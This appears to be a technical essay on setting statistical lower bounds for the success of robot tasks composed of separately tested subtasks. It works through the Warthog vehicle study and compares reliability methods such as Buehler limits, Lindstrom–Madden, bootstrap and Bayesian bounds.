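If the lower bound for one subtask is too high, the bound for the whole task can still be correct. In a fixed chain, the other bounds are usually far enough below the true probabilities to more than compensate, and the next section uses this slack to get a better bound. But the slack can disappear when an optimiser chooses between routes, because it tends to select subtasks with high bounds, and those bounds are the most likely to be too high.

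For example, suppose a robot can leave a room by any of six doors, with a separate policy for each, and all six policies have p = 0.95. The tester runs each policy 59 times. A policy gets a perfect score in 4.8% of such tests, and its 95% lower bound is then 0.9505, slightly above the true value. There is a 26% chance that at least one of the six gets a perfect score, in which case the optimiser chooses that door and the claim is wrong.

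*Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (Bray and Cheng, 2026) describes the same problem in robots built from modules that dock and undock. The method uses one 12-second test drive to predict how well each shape the robot could take would move in each direction. That one drive leads to hundreds of decisions, so if each bound is right 90% of the time, at least one is almost sure to be wrong. Choosing the shape with the best prediction also favours bounds that are too high.

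### Dividing the error allowance

Write Eᵢ for the event that the bound for subtask i exceeds the true pᵢ, and αᵢ for the error allowance of that bound. Then

Pr(at least one bound is too high) ≤ Pr(E₁) + … + Pr(E_k) ≤ α₁ + … + α_k

The first step is to apply the union bound. The probability that at least one of the k confidence bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities, because the sum counts an outcome with two errors twice. If each bound has an error probability of at most α/k, the probability of any error is at most α. This is the Bonferroni correction, which *CORE-RL* applied to its nine noise settings.

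If the tests are independent, the tester can use a slightly larger share. Write a for the allowance of each bound. All k bounds are then correct with probability at least (1 − a)^k, and setting this equal to 1 − α gives

a = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k)

For six subtasks and α = 0.05, this share is 0.00851, while the union bound gives 0.00833. If no rollout fails, the tester needs 475 rollouts with the first share and 477 with the second to show that p is at least 0.99. The two are close because the union bound overcounts only the cases where several bounds are wrong at once, which are rare when each bound is wrong less than 1% of the time. Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend the version for independent tests but note that its advantage shrinks as the allowance gets smaller or the number of estimates grows.

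Even dropping the correction may change little. *SafeRestore* (2026), a study of industrial image restoration, computed Clopper–Pearson upper bounds on two error rates and divided an allowance of 0.10 between them. In one case the bounds were 0.167 and 0.162, both above the limit of 0.15. The correction for independent tests gave the same bounds to three decimal places. Using the full 0.10 for each bound lowered them to 0.157 and 0.152, still above the limit.

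The formula for *a* requires the tests to be independent, but the subtasks don't have to fail independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two copies of one language model usually fail on the same missions. If the tester runs each copy on its own random sample of missions, the two bounds are independent, even though the copies will still tend to fail together in use. The union bound requires neither kind of independence, so it is the safer choice, and it adds only two rollouts in 477.

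### Putting lower bounds into the high-level model

The tester can enter the lower bounds in the high-level model as if they were the true probabilities, because raising any p_c can never lower the predicted task success. To see why, write W for the chance of reaching the goal from the doorway where subtask c ends. If the agent starts c, its chance of reaching the goal is

p_c · W + (1 − p_c) · 0 = p_c · W

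The second term is zero because, in the models of Neary and colleagues, every failure leads to a state from which the agent never recovers. Since W can't be negative, a higher p_c never lowers the result. The same holds at every doorway, and therefore for the whole route. So if all the bounds are correct, the model's prediction is no higher than it would be with the true probabilities.

Using lower bounds for the subtasks may not give a lower bound on overall success if the agent continues after a failure. Suppose a robot opens a door with probability p and reaches a room from which it completes the task with probability 0.90. If it fails to open the door, it takes a corridor from which the probability is 0.95. The overall probability of success is 0.95 − 0.05p, which falls as p rises, so using a lower bound on p would overestimate it. The tester then also needs an upper bound on p, and has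 to solve the model for the worst values within the intervals.

A subtask in the high-level model has only two outcomes, so one bound on its success probability is enough. Meggendorfer and colleagues also identify parts of a model that need no share of the allowance, such as an action with only one possible outcome or a state from which the goal is out of reach. For example, if a labyrinth room leads only to dead ends, the tester can set its p_c to zero without running its policy.

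Bhardwaj and colleagues show what can be guaranteed without a condition like the theorem's, which requires a bound from every entry state. If the tester knows only how often each of m agents succeeds, not how their failures coincide, the guaranteed probability that all of them succeed is 1 minus the sum of their failure probabilities. For four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, this is zero. When the agents are very reliable, the guarantee is close to the success probability they would have if they failed independently. For six agents that each succeed 99.15% of the time, it is 94.9%, compared with 95.0% under independence.

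### Routes chosen after seeing the results

If the engineers choose the route before the final test, the tester needs to divide α only among the subtasks on that route. If they choose it using the same rollouts that produce the bounds, the tester has to divide α among all the subtasks that could have been on it, including those the optimiser rejected.

In the labyrinth, the chosen detour uses five of the twelve subtasks. Suppose each subtask must be reliable enough that five together succeed with probability at least 0.95. If the route is fixed, each subtask needs 449 rollouts without a failure, or 2,245 in total. To leave the choice open, the tester divides α by twelve, which raises the number to 535 for each subtask and 6,420 for all twelve. The smaller share of α adds only 19% per subtask, and most of the extra rollouts come from testing seven more policies. Testing therefore takes fewer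 rollouts if the engineers choose the route with rough estimates and test only that route with new rollouts. Testing all twelve makes sense if they expect to change the route later, because the bounds then hold for any combination of subtasks.

Bray and Cheng needed this freedom because a robot that can take many shapes has to compare them before choosing one. One test drive covers an average of about 20 shapes and ten directions of movement, so dividing an allowed error probability of 0.10 equally among the roughly 200 bounds would leave about 0.0005 for each. They instead calibrated a single safety margin in simulation so that all the bounds from one test drive are correct together with 90% probability. In their simulated tests, the robot accepted a job that its new shape couldn't do after 0.95% of the test drives. The method approved 72.8% of the jobs that single faulty modules could do,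 compared with 51.8% for the best earlier method.

*Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2022) offers a compromise. It uses a small part of the allowance to rule out options that had no realistic chance of being chosen, and divides the rest among those that remain. In an example with 1,000 points in a time series, this made the confidence band about 1.5 times narrower. The gain would be smaller in the labyrinth. Even if the method ruled out six of the twelve subtasks using only 5% of the allowance, the number of rollouts per subtask would fall by about 12%.

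The same rule applies to tests meant to show that an AI agent can't complete a dangerous task. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider evaluations that split such a task into milestones and start the agent at each one. If the agent always fails, the tester can compute an upper bound on its chance of completing the whole task. The tester may skip some milestones, but must either choose which ones before seeing any results or separately calibrate the rule for choosing them.

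Their results also depend heavily on whether the model assumes that the agent keeps its progress after a failure. With four milestones and ten failed attempts at each, a tester can claim with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. This claim holds for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

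### The Warthog study

In *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023) applied the labyrinth method to a Warthog, a four-wheeled robot vehicle. It had to drive around a building and reach a goal with probability at least 0.95. They defined ten subtasks, which let it pass the building on either side. A subtask could start anywhere within 3 metres of a given point and 0.5 radians of a given heading, and it ended when the vehicle was within 1 metre and 0.4 radians of its target.

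They trained each policy for a million steps in a simple simulator that models the vehicle's movement and assumes perfect knowledge of its position. They then ran each one 100 times from random entry states. The optimiser chose a route with six subtasks, and only the fifth, c₄, fell short of its requirement. More training raised its success rate from 0.90 to 1.00. The last column of the table gives the Clopper–Pearson lower bound for each final result, using an error allowance of 0.05/6.

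| Subtask | Required | First rate | Final rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.953 |
| c₁ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.916 |
| c₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.953 |
| c₃ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.953 |
| c₄ | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.953 |
| c₅ | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.901 |
| Product | 0.903 | 0.856 | 0.9506 | 0.68 |

The final rates multiply to 0.9506, and Neary and colleagues conclude that the composed system will meet the requirement of 0.95. One more failure anywhere in the 600 rollouts would have brought the product below 0.95. (The printed requirements multiply to only 0.903, so the one for c₄ is probably a misprint. Given the other five, c₄ would have needed 0.9994.)

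With 95% confidence, the same counts guarantee a success probability of only about 0.68. Most of the drop from 0.95 comes from the number of rollouts. Dividing the allowance accounts for only 0.09 of it, since uncorrected 95% bounds would give a product of 0.77. Six perfect scores in 100 rollouts each would have given a product of 0.75, so no possible result would have been enough.

Even 0.68 is slightly too high, because the optimiser chose the route using success rates from the same kind of test. If the tester divides the allowance among all ten subtasks, the product falls to 0.66. The bounds also apply to the average success rate over entry states, while the theorem requires a bound for the worst entry state.

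Neary and colleagues next tested the policies in a more detailed simulator that runs the vehicle's actual control software, and then on the vehicle itself. All five runs in the simulator and all four on the vehicle followed nearly the same path to the goal. The vehicle runs are encouraging, but four successes in four runs give a 95% lower confidence bound of only 0.47 on the success probability.

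They then blocked the route with a barricade and added it to the simple simulator. The estimate for c₂ fell to zero and more training didn't help, so the optimiser sent the vehicle around the other side of the building. The new route reused c₀ and c₅ and needed four newly trained policies, c₆ to c₉. It succeeded in all five runs in the detailed simulator.

This route failed on the real vehicle. The policy for c₈ could never turn far enough to reach the required heading, probably because the simulators didn't model turning on loose gravel accurately. Neither a higher confidence level nor more simulated rollouts would have revealed the problem.

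Splitting the task made the repair easier. Neary and colleagues changed the headings in the entry and exit conditions of c₈ so that the vehicle could turn less sharply, retrained c₇, c₈ and c₉, and kept the other policies. They report that the vehicle then completed the route consistently, but don't say how many times they ran it. They had to retrain c₇ and c₉ because the exit conditions of one subtask are the entry conditions of the next. For the same reason, any bounds for those three subtasks would no longer have been valid, while bounds for the other three would still have held in the simulator.

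### The budget for six subtasks

To plan a test that could support the Warthog's requirement, suppose the six subtasks share it equally. Each then has to succeed with probability at least 0.95^(1/6) ≈ 0.9915, and each bound has an error allowance of 0.05/6. Using the formula for a test with no allowed failures,

n = ln(0.05/6) / ln(0.95^(1/6)) = −4.7875 / −0.008549 = 560.01

which rounds up to 561 rollouts per subtask, or 3,366 in total. At two minutes per rollout, a robot would need 112 hours. For k equal subtasks, a required task success P and an error allowance α, the general formula is

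n = k · ln(k/α) / ln(1/P)

The number of subtasks appears twice in this formula. The k in front is there because each subtask may use only a k-th of the task's allowed failures. The k inside the logarithm comes from dividing the error allowance, and it has much less effect. For P = 0.95 and 95% confidence, the budget grows like this:

| Subtasks | Rollouts per subtask | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
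| 3 | 240 | 720 |
| 6 | 561 | 3,366 |
| 12 | 1,283 | 15,396 |
| 24 | 2,889 | 69,336 |

Doubling the number of subtasks more than quadruples the total number of rollouts. In return, the tester gets a separate certificate for every subtask and can combine them in any route. A claim about only one fixed chain requires far fewer rollouts, as the next section shows.

The next table keeps six subtasks and changes either the confidence or the required task success.

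| Required task success | Confidence | Rollouts per subtask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 479 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 561 |
| 0.95 | 99% | 749 |
| 0.95 | 99.9% | 1,018 |
| 0.90 | 95% | 273 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 2,859 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 28,711 |

A tester with some rollouts to spare can raise the confidence level a lot, but the required success probability only slightly. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes 1.8 times as many rollouts, while raising the required success probability from 0.95 to 0.999 takes 51 times as many, even though the error allowance and the acceptable failure probability each become 50 times smaller.

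These plans allow no failures, so good policies often fail them. Six policies with p = 0.999 would complete all 3,366 rollouts without a failure only 3.4% of the time. With about 1,390 rollouts per subtask, the tester can allow up to four failures per subtask, and the same six policies would all pass about 92% of the time.

The shares don't have to be equal. When a bound has to hold over T time steps, the simple approach requires a confidence of 1 − α/T at each step. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites work that gets tighter results by weighting the steps differently. In a chain of subtasks, it helps most to divide the allowed failure probability unequally. For tests that require every rollout to succeed, the total time is shortest when each subtask's share of that probability is proportional to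 the square root of its rollout time. If five subtasks run in a simulator at 2.5 seconds per rollout and a sixth needs a real robot at two minutes, the sixth should get about seven times the share of each of the others.

The tester then has to show a success probability of only 0.971 for the robot's subtask, which takes 161 rollouts and about five hours, instead of 561 rollouts and 19 hours. For each of the other five, the tester has to show 0.9957, which takes 1,114 rollouts. That adds about two hours of simulation. The tester has to fix the shares before the test, because moving them towards the subtasks that did badly would be another way of choosing after seeing the results.

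### Choosing α for the task

The usual 95% is a convention, and a tester who knows what a wrong certificate would cost can do better. Let D be that cost, r the cost of one rollout, and π the share of tested systems that are inadequate. Wrong certificates then cost at most π · α · D per test on average, while the rollouts cost r · k² · ln(k/α) / ln(1/P). The sum is smallest when

α = r · k² / (π · D · ln(1/P))

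For six subtasks and P = 0.95, α should be about 702 · r / (π · D). If a rollout costs $5 (r), one system in ten is inadequate (π = 0.1) and a wrong certificate costs $1 million (D), α should be about 0.035. If D is $10 million, α should be 0.0035, and the number of rollouts per subtask rises from 602 to 871.

*Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024) notes that researchers are told they can't find the best α without good information about the costs of errors and the share of hypotheses that are true. Lacking that information matters less here, because a smaller α adds relatively few rollouts. If the tester overestimates the damage by a factor of ten, the test takes 45% more rollouts than it should have. Setting π to 1 is always cautious.

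If the number of rollouts is fixed, however, a smaller α makes more good systems fail the test. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) weighs the losses from both kinds of error and points out that a stricter threshold can raise the expected loss as well as lower it. A tester who lowers α should also add enough rollouts to keep a good system's chance of passing the same.

The choice of α also depends on the number of certificates. If a laboratory wants at most a 5% chance of issuing any wrong certificate in 100 tests, it has to use α = 0.0005 for each task. With six subtasks, that takes 1,099 rollouts per subtask, about twice the usual 561.

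The share of certificates that are wrong also depends on who applies. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants have inadequate systems. Up to 45 of these could pass at α = 0.05, and even if all 100 good systems pass, 31% of the certificates would be wrong. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that regulators can be overrun by poor applications if bluffing is profitable. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes a company that knows its drug doesn't work but would earn a billion dollars from selling it. With a 5% chance of approval, the company can expect a profit of $40 million after paying for the trial.

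The same calculation applies to robot policies. A vendor with an inadequate system passes at most 5% of the time, so taking the test can't be profitable on average unless the certificate is worth more than 20 times the cost of the test. At $5 per rollout, the 3,366-rollout test costs $16,830, so such a vendor may profit on average if the certificate is worth more than $336,600. For more valuable certificates, the buyer can lower α or make the vendor pay for a longer test.

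*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models a regulator who chooses the threshold while applicants weigh the cost of each sample against their expected revenue. It notes that drug approval typically takes either two successful trials with p-values below 0.05 or one large trial with a p-value below 0.005. The probability that a useless drug passes two independent trials is at most 1 in 400. Another approach replaces the single threshold with a reward that grows with the evidence. In the drug example of *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026), the company accepts the rules before collecting any data, and the regulator then uses the trial result to decide how widely the company may sell the treatment. A buyer of robot policies could similarly allow a policy with a short test record to run only under supervision.

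### Guarantees for tasks the policy has not met

The bounds so far apply to subtasks that the tester has tried. Schnitzer and colleagues extend the approach to new tasks drawn at random from the same source as those in the test, such as a robot that may have a different weight each time. Their method has to divide its confidence between two kinds of error, because the tester sees only some of the tasks and only some of the possible rollouts in each. It works as follows:

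1. Draw n tasks at random, run the policy m times in each, and compute a lower bound on its performance in each task. Each of these bounds has an error allowance of β.
2. Choose a performance threshold B in advance, and count the tasks whose bounds fall below it. Call this number b.
3. Compute a number ε such that, with confidence 1 − δ, the policy performs at level B or better on at least a share 1 − ε of all tasks.

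For the third step, write Bin(n, q) for the number of successes in n trials with success probability q. The theorem gives ε as the solution of

Pr(Bin(n − b, 1 − β) ≥ K) − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = Pr(Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K)

The first term is the chance that at least K of the n − b remaining bounds are correct. The right-hand side is the chance of drawing at most n − K bad tasks if a share ε of all tasks is bad. Setting K to n − b requires all the remaining bounds to be correct. With a smaller K, a few bounds can be wrong, but they count as bad tasks.

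The tester can try every K after seeing the results and keep the best answer, because the theorem divides δ among the n + 1 possible values of K. It doesn't divide δ among values of β, so the tester has to choose β before the test.

A larger β raises the bound for each task, but more of the bounds may be wrong, so the guarantee covers a smaller share of new tasks. The table shows this for 200 tasks with 1,000 rollouts each, assuming every rollout succeeds and δ is 0.01.

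| β | Highest B that a perfect score supports | Guaranteed share of new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.997 | 76% |
| 0.0001 | 0.991 | 92.8% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.984 | 94.9% |

Using ordinary 95% bounds for the individual tasks would be a poor choice, because reducing β from 0.05 to 0.0001 lowers the supported success probability by only 0.006 and extends the guarantee from 76% of new tasks to almost 93%. A further thousandfold reduction adds only two percentage points. The share can't exceed 95.2% however small β is, because the tester has seen only 200 tasks. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend a β of about δ/n, which is 0.00005 here. This gives nearly the same result as 0.0001, the value they used in their experiments.

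They tested the method on a grid with two slippery bridges, two simulated running and walking robots with varying mass and size, and a robot that follows changing instructions about which zones to visit. The guarantees, which used at most 200,000 rollouts per policy, were correct in all cases and close to the performance measured in ten million separate runs. An earlier method by some of the same researchers estimates the probability of every individual step and has to divide its confidence among all of them. Its guarantees were weaker on the same grid and became much weaker on a larger one, while the new method's guarantees stayed about as close to the measured performance as before.

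A tester could also apply the theorem to a single subtask by treating each entry state as a separate task. For the middle row of the table, the tester could then claim with 99% confidence that the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.991 from at least 92.8% of its entry states. This is more informative than a bound on the average, from which the tester can't tell how many entry states are weak. But the composition theorem needs a bound for every entry state, which this method doesn't provide.

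## Bounding the whole task directly from the subtask counts

The Warthog's six subtasks had 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 3 failures in 100 rollouts each. Multiplying six separate lower bounds gave a lower bound of only 0.68 on the task's success probability at 95% confidence. Calculating a single bound for the whole task from the same 600 rollouts gives about 0.90.

Multiplying the six bounds wastes evidence because it assumes that every subtask is as bad as its test allows at the same time. Each bound is the success probability at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a chance of 0.05/6, or 1 in 120. If all six policies were that weak, the chance of six results this good would be (1/120)⁶, or about 3 in ten trillion, while the tester only wanted protection against misleadingly good results with a chance of 1 in 20.

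### Buehler's limit for a series system

Reliability engineers have the same problem with machines that are too expensive to test whole. A missile is a series system because it hits its target only if the engine, guidance and fuse all work. Most of the data come from tests of the parts. *Point and Interval Estimation of Series System Reliability Using Small Data Sets* (Willits, 1994) describes a US Air Force model with ten parts in series, for which some new weapons had fewer than ten tests.

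R. J. Buehler published an exact method for two parts in 1957, and others extended it to more. It works as follows:

1. Before the test, rank all the possible outcomes from best to worst. The usual ranking multiplies the success rates of the parts.
2. After the test, list every outcome that ranks at least as high as the observed one.
3. For each candidate set of true success probabilities p₁, …, p_k, calculate the chance of getting an outcome on the list. Keep the candidate if this chance is above the error allowance α.
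4. Find the lowest product p₁ · … · p_k among the remaining candidates. This is the lower bound for the system.

With only one part, this is the Clopper–Pearson method.

Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, gives an example of a two-part system in which the first part passed four of six tests and the second passed seven of eight. Nine of the 63 possible outcomes rank at least as high as this one. At 90% confidence, Buehler's limit is 0.315, while the product of two separate bounds, each with half the error allowance, is 0.144.

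The proof resembles the one for Clopper–Pearson. Whatever the true success probabilities are, outcomes so good that the chance of doing at least as well is α or less occur with total probability at most α. After any other outcome, the true probabilities are among the remaining candidates, so the lowest product among those candidates can't be higher than the true product. Li also proves that no other valid bound that respects the same ranking can be higher.

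Different rankings give different limits, so the tester has to choose the ranking before seeing the results. Strangely, the confidence interval can also get longer as the estimated reliability rises. *A comment on Buehler optimal confidence bounds for series systems reliability* (1991) gives examples.

### Tests without failures

If no part fails, only one outcome is on the list, and the calculation becomes very simple. Suppose part i passes all of its nᵢ tests, and let m be the smallest of these numbers. Write R for the product of the pᵢ. The chance of the perfect result is

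p₁^n₁ · p₂^n₂ · … · p_k^n_k ≤ (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k)^m = R^m

because each pᵢ is at most 1, so lowering its exponent to m can't make the product smaller. A candidate therefore survives only if R^m is above α. The two sides are equal when all the weakness is in the part with the fewest tests and the others are perfect, so the bound can't be improved:

L = α^(1/m)

For six and eight tests at 90% confidence, this gives 0.1^(1/6) = 0.681. The product of separate bounds is 0.417.

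Assuming that the two parts are equally reliable can make the limit too high. Under that assumption, the chance of a perfect result is R⁷, which gives a limit of 0.720. But if the first part has a success probability of 0.71 and the second never fails, the system's reliability is 0.71 and a perfect result occurs 12.8% of the time. The limit of 0.720 would then be too high more often than the allowed 10%. Assuming that all the weakness is in one part isn't always right either. Li shows that if two parts each pass only one of four tests, the lowest product occurs when they are equally unreliable.

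For a chain of subtasks, the formula means that 59 successes in 59 rollouts of each subtask support a task success probability of at least 0.95 at 95% confidence, however many subtasks there are. Six subtasks need 354 rollouts, compared with 3,366 for the plan with separate bounds. The number per subtask stays the same because each added subtask also adds 59 rollouts that could reveal a failure. If a weakness is spread over six policies, it could show up in any of the 354 rollouts.

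The same claim would take exactly 59 full-task runs, because the subtask rollouts can be joined into 59 virtual runs of the task. The first rollout of every subtask makes up the first virtual run, the second rollout of every subtask makes up the second, and so on. These virtual runs are independent, and each succeeds if all its parts do, which has probability R.

The same argument gives a valid bound when some rollouts fail. Each failed rollout makes at most one virtual run fail, so the number of failed virtual runs is at most the total number of failures. The tester can add up the failures across subtasks and use the Clopper–Pearson bound for that many failures in m rollouts. For the Warthog, five failures in 100 give a lower bound of 0.898.

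The test plans for a single subtask then work for a whole chain, as long as the limit on failures applies to the total across all subtasks. One of those plans showed that p is at least 0.95 with up to five failures in 208 rollouts. For six subtasks, it takes 208 rollouts of each, or 1,248 in total. Six policies that each succeed with probability 0.999 would pass this test 99.8% of the time, but would pass the 3,366-rollout plan only 3.4% of the time.

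### Subtask tests compared with full-task tests

If each of the six subtasks takes a sixth of the time of the full task, 59 rollouts of each take about as long as 59 full-task runs, plus the time for extra resets. Testing the subtasks separately therefore doesn't save time when the claim is about one fixed chain, though it has other advantages.

The same rollouts can be used to bound many routes. A lower bound on the product of all twelve subtasks' success probabilities in the labyrinth also holds for every route that uses each subtask at most once, because leaving out a subtask can only raise the product. If all twelve succeed in 59 out of 59 rollouts, the tester can claim at least 0.95 for every such route after 708 rollouts, compared with 6,420 for separate bounds. However, a single weak subtask lowers this bound for all the routes, including those that avoid it. The tester can't simply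 drop that subtask after seeing the results, so separate bounds are safer when some policies may turn out badly.

Short rollouts also make it easier to test the later subtasks. A full-task run that fails in the second room gives no information about the fifth. Separate tests show which policy failed, and they can run in parallel or in different places. In the earlier example with five simulated subtasks and one on a real robot, the robot would need 59 runs (about two hours) instead of 161.

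However, testing subtasks separately requires a model of how they fit together. The product equals the task's success probability only if each subtask succeeds as often in the chain as in its own test, and if nothing else can go wrong between subtasks. The earlier caveats about the Warthog's route and its worst entry states also apply to the 0.898. Full-task runs include the real handovers, so they need none of these assumptions about the subtasks.

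### Computing the limit with failures

Adding up the failures is slightly more cautious than necessary. Buehler's exact limit is hard to compute because the search in step 4 has one dimension per subtask. Stopping the search early gives an answer that is too high.

In the example with six and eight perfect results, an optimiser might try a success probability of 0.85 for both parts. The chance of a perfect result is then 10.3%, just above the 10% limit, so this candidate survives, and its product is 0.7225. But a system whose parts succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9 has a true reliability of 0.72, so a reported bound of 0.7225 would be too high for it. That system gets a perfect result 11.3% of the time. The product for any surviving candidate is therefore an upper limit on the correct bound, and may not equal it.

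Li's program computes a bound that starts at zero and rises toward the answer, so the bound is valid whenever the program stops. The program divides the space of possible success probabilities into boxes and checks two corners of each. The corner where all the subtasks are most reliable has the highest chance of a good outcome, so the program can discard the whole box if that chance is below α. The corner where they are least reliable has the lowest product of success probabilities. The program reports the lowest such product among the remaining boxes, then splits boxes to improve the bound.

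For the two-part examples, the method got within 0.00001 of the exact limit in at most 2,904 splits and 0.28 seconds. Li names the number of parts as the main obstacle and hasn't yet tested the method on more than two. Willits had found a general solution impractical for four or more parts, and Gong, He and Li (2025), in *Transform-Resampled Double Bootstrap Percentile with Applications in System Reliability Assessment*, still describe exact methods as limited to simple systems.

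### The Lindstrom–Madden method

D. L. Lindstrom and J. H. Madden proposed a much simpler approximation, which treats the whole system as one part with a fractional number of failures. Michalowicz (1984), in *Calculation of Lower Confidence Bounds on System Reliability*, gives it in four steps:

1. Multiply the success rates of the parts to get R̂.
2. Let N be the smallest number of tests on any part.
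3. Calculate the equivalent number of failures, F = N · (1 − R̂).
4. Compute the binomial lower bound for F failures in N tests.

F is usually not a whole number, but the Beta formula for the Clopper–Pearson bound still works and gives L as the α-quantile of Beta(N − F, F + 1).

For the Warthog, R̂ is 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506 and N is 100, so F is 4.94. In SciPy, `beta.ppf(0.05, 95.06, 5.94)` returns about 0.8985. Adding up the failures gave almost the same number, 0.8977.

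The proof of this method has had problems. R. S. Sudakov argued in the 1970s that Buehler's limit always lies between the Lindstrom–Madden bound and the bound with F rounded down. *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems* (Harris and Soms, 1980) simplified the proof and extended it to other rankings. In one of the paper's examples, three parts had 0, 3 and 0 failures in 10, 12 and 30 tests, and the theorem puts the 90% limit between 0.500 and 0.525. For the Warthog, it would put the 95% limit between 0.8985 and 0.911.

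Eleven years later, Harris and Soms published counterexamples to Sudakov's results and their own in *Theory and counterexamples for confidence limits on system reliability* (1991). According to the abstract, the results still hold in numerical examples with two parts at the confidence levels used in practice. These examples are reassuring, but they don't prove that the results hold for six subtasks.

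Simulations also support the method. Willits computed bounds for 32 hypothetical systems with five or ten parts and four or ten tests of each part, using 5,000 simulated data sets per system. The 90% Lindstrom–Madden bounds were correct at least 91.6% of the time for every system, and the 95% bounds at least 96.2%. For 21 systems, the 90% bounds were always correct, but many of these results are weak evidence for the method. With four tests per part, the 90% bound can't exceed 0.1^(1/4) = 0.56, so it can't be wrong for a system more reliable than that.

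A tester who needs a guarantee can add up the failures instead, which loosens the bound only slightly when the subtasks are reliable and have equal numbers of rollouts. The difference grows when failures are common or the numbers of rollouts are very unequal. If one subtask has 1,000 rollouts with 10 failures and another has 100 with none, the Lindstrom–Madden method gives one equivalent failure in 100, while adding up the failures gives ten. The tester can avoid most of this difference by deciding in advance to use only the first 100 rollouts of each subtask, which would typically include about one of the ten failures.

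### Maximus, bootstrap and Bayesian bounds

The Lindstrom–Madden rule is also part of a larger method called Maximus, which came from a US government working group on the reliability of nuclear weapons. *Lower confidence bounds on system reliability using component data* (1984) describes how Maximus reduces a system's test data to an equivalent number of tests and failures, including when the system has backup parts. The bounds are approximate, but the paper describes them as conservative at the confidence levels of interest.

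The bootstrap uses simulation instead of the equivalent test. The tester treats each observed success rate as the true success probability, simulates the whole set of tests thousands of times, and multiplies the simulated success rates each time. The 5% quantile of these products serves as the 95% lower bound.

This method becomes unreliable for good policies. If a subtask has no observed failures, its simulated success rate is always 1, whether it had two rollouts or 100. If none of the six Warthog subtasks had failed in any rollout, the bootstrap bound would have been 1. Leemis (2006), in *Lower System Reliability Bounds from Binary Failure Data Using Bootstrapping*, tested the method on three parts in series with 23, 28 and 84 tests. The nominal 95% bounds were correct 95.8% of the time when each part had a true reliability of 0.60, but only 91.2% of the time at 0.90 and 73.8% at 0.99.

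Bayesian methods start from a prior for each subtask's success probability and calculate the distribution of the product. The choice of prior matters more here than for a single subtask. Uniform priors for six subtasks imply an average success probability of only (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, for the whole task. With these priors, the lower bound for the Warthog is about 0.84. *Lower Confidence Bounds for Binomial Series System* (Schuberg, 2019), a free R package, includes a method that uses subtask priors that combine into a uniform prior for the whole task. This raises the bound to about 0.90. The package also includes the Lindstrom–Madden method and several others.

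| Method | 95% lower bound for the Warthog counts | Proved to have 95% coverage? |
|---|---|---|
| Product of six separate bounds | 0.68 | Yes |
| Bayesian, uniform prior for each subtask | 0.84 | No |
| Clopper–Pearson with the total number of failures | 0.898 | Yes |
| Lindstrom–Madden | 0.899 | No |
| Bayesian, uniform prior for the task | 0.90 | No |
| Bootstrap | 0.91 | No |

*Comparison of three methods for calculating lower confidence limits on system reliability* (Martz and Duran, 1985) tested Maximus, the bootstrap and a Bayesian method on 20 simulated systems. Maximus was generally best for medium to large series systems of reliable parts with few tests each, and for small series systems with repeated parts. The Bayesian method was generally best for medium to large series systems of reliable parts with more tests, and for small series systems without repeated parts. The bootstrap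 did best for highly reliable systems with backups.

Maximus is therefore the best method in this comparison for a long chain of good policies with few rollouts, but its bounds aren't necessarily valid, because Leemis notes that the coverage here also differed from the stated confidence. Accurate prior knowledge can help. In simulations by Willits, a Bayesian method usually gave higher bounds than Lindstrom–Madden when the prior means were within 20% of the true reliabilities. With inaccurate priors, it did much worse. For one system with a true reliability of 0.996, its average 90% bound was 0.14, compared with 0.56 for Lindstrom–Madden.

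Gong and colleagues developed a faster version of the double bootstrap, which resamples the resampled data to correct the coverage. Their version applies to measurements of how long parts last, not to counts of successes.

### Combining full-task and subtask runs

A tester often has some full-task runs as well as separate subtask tests. If the series model is right, each full-task run is another trial with success probability R, just like a virtual run. Forty rollouts of each subtask and 19 full-task runs, all successful, therefore support the same claim as 59 successes of either kind alone. All the trials must come from the same environment, so the Warthog's four real drives can't be added to its simulated rollouts.

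Maranzano and Spall (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Reliability Estimation from Subsystem and Full-System Tests*, combine the two kinds of data when some tests fail. They find the subsystem reliabilities that make all the observed results together most probable. In one example, an aircraft missile system has nine subsystems. The subsystem tests alone imply a system reliability of 0.954, while 191 of 205 full-system tests succeeded, a rate of 0.932. The combined estimate is 0.941, with a 90% bootstrap interval from 0.920 to 0.961. The two separate estimates differ by less than one standard deviation, so combining the data is reasonable.

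Adding full-system tests narrowed the interval much more than adding tests of one subsystem. With 1,000 full-system tests at the same success rate, the interval's width fell from 0.041 to 0.024. Raising the number of tests of one subsystem from 250 to 1,000 reduced the width only to 0.040.

Full-system tests also protect against errors in the model, such as a missing part or a hidden dependence between parts. Maranzano and Spall calculated test plans for a case where the model might be wrong by five percentage points, assuming that one full-system test costs as much as four sets of subsystem tests. With full-system tests alone, the tester needs 29 to reach a typical error of 0.05. The cheapest of three mixed plans used 22 full-system tests and 21 sets of subsystem tests, and cost only 6% less. A plan with 17 full-system tests and 50 sets of subsystem tests cost more than full-system tests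 alone.

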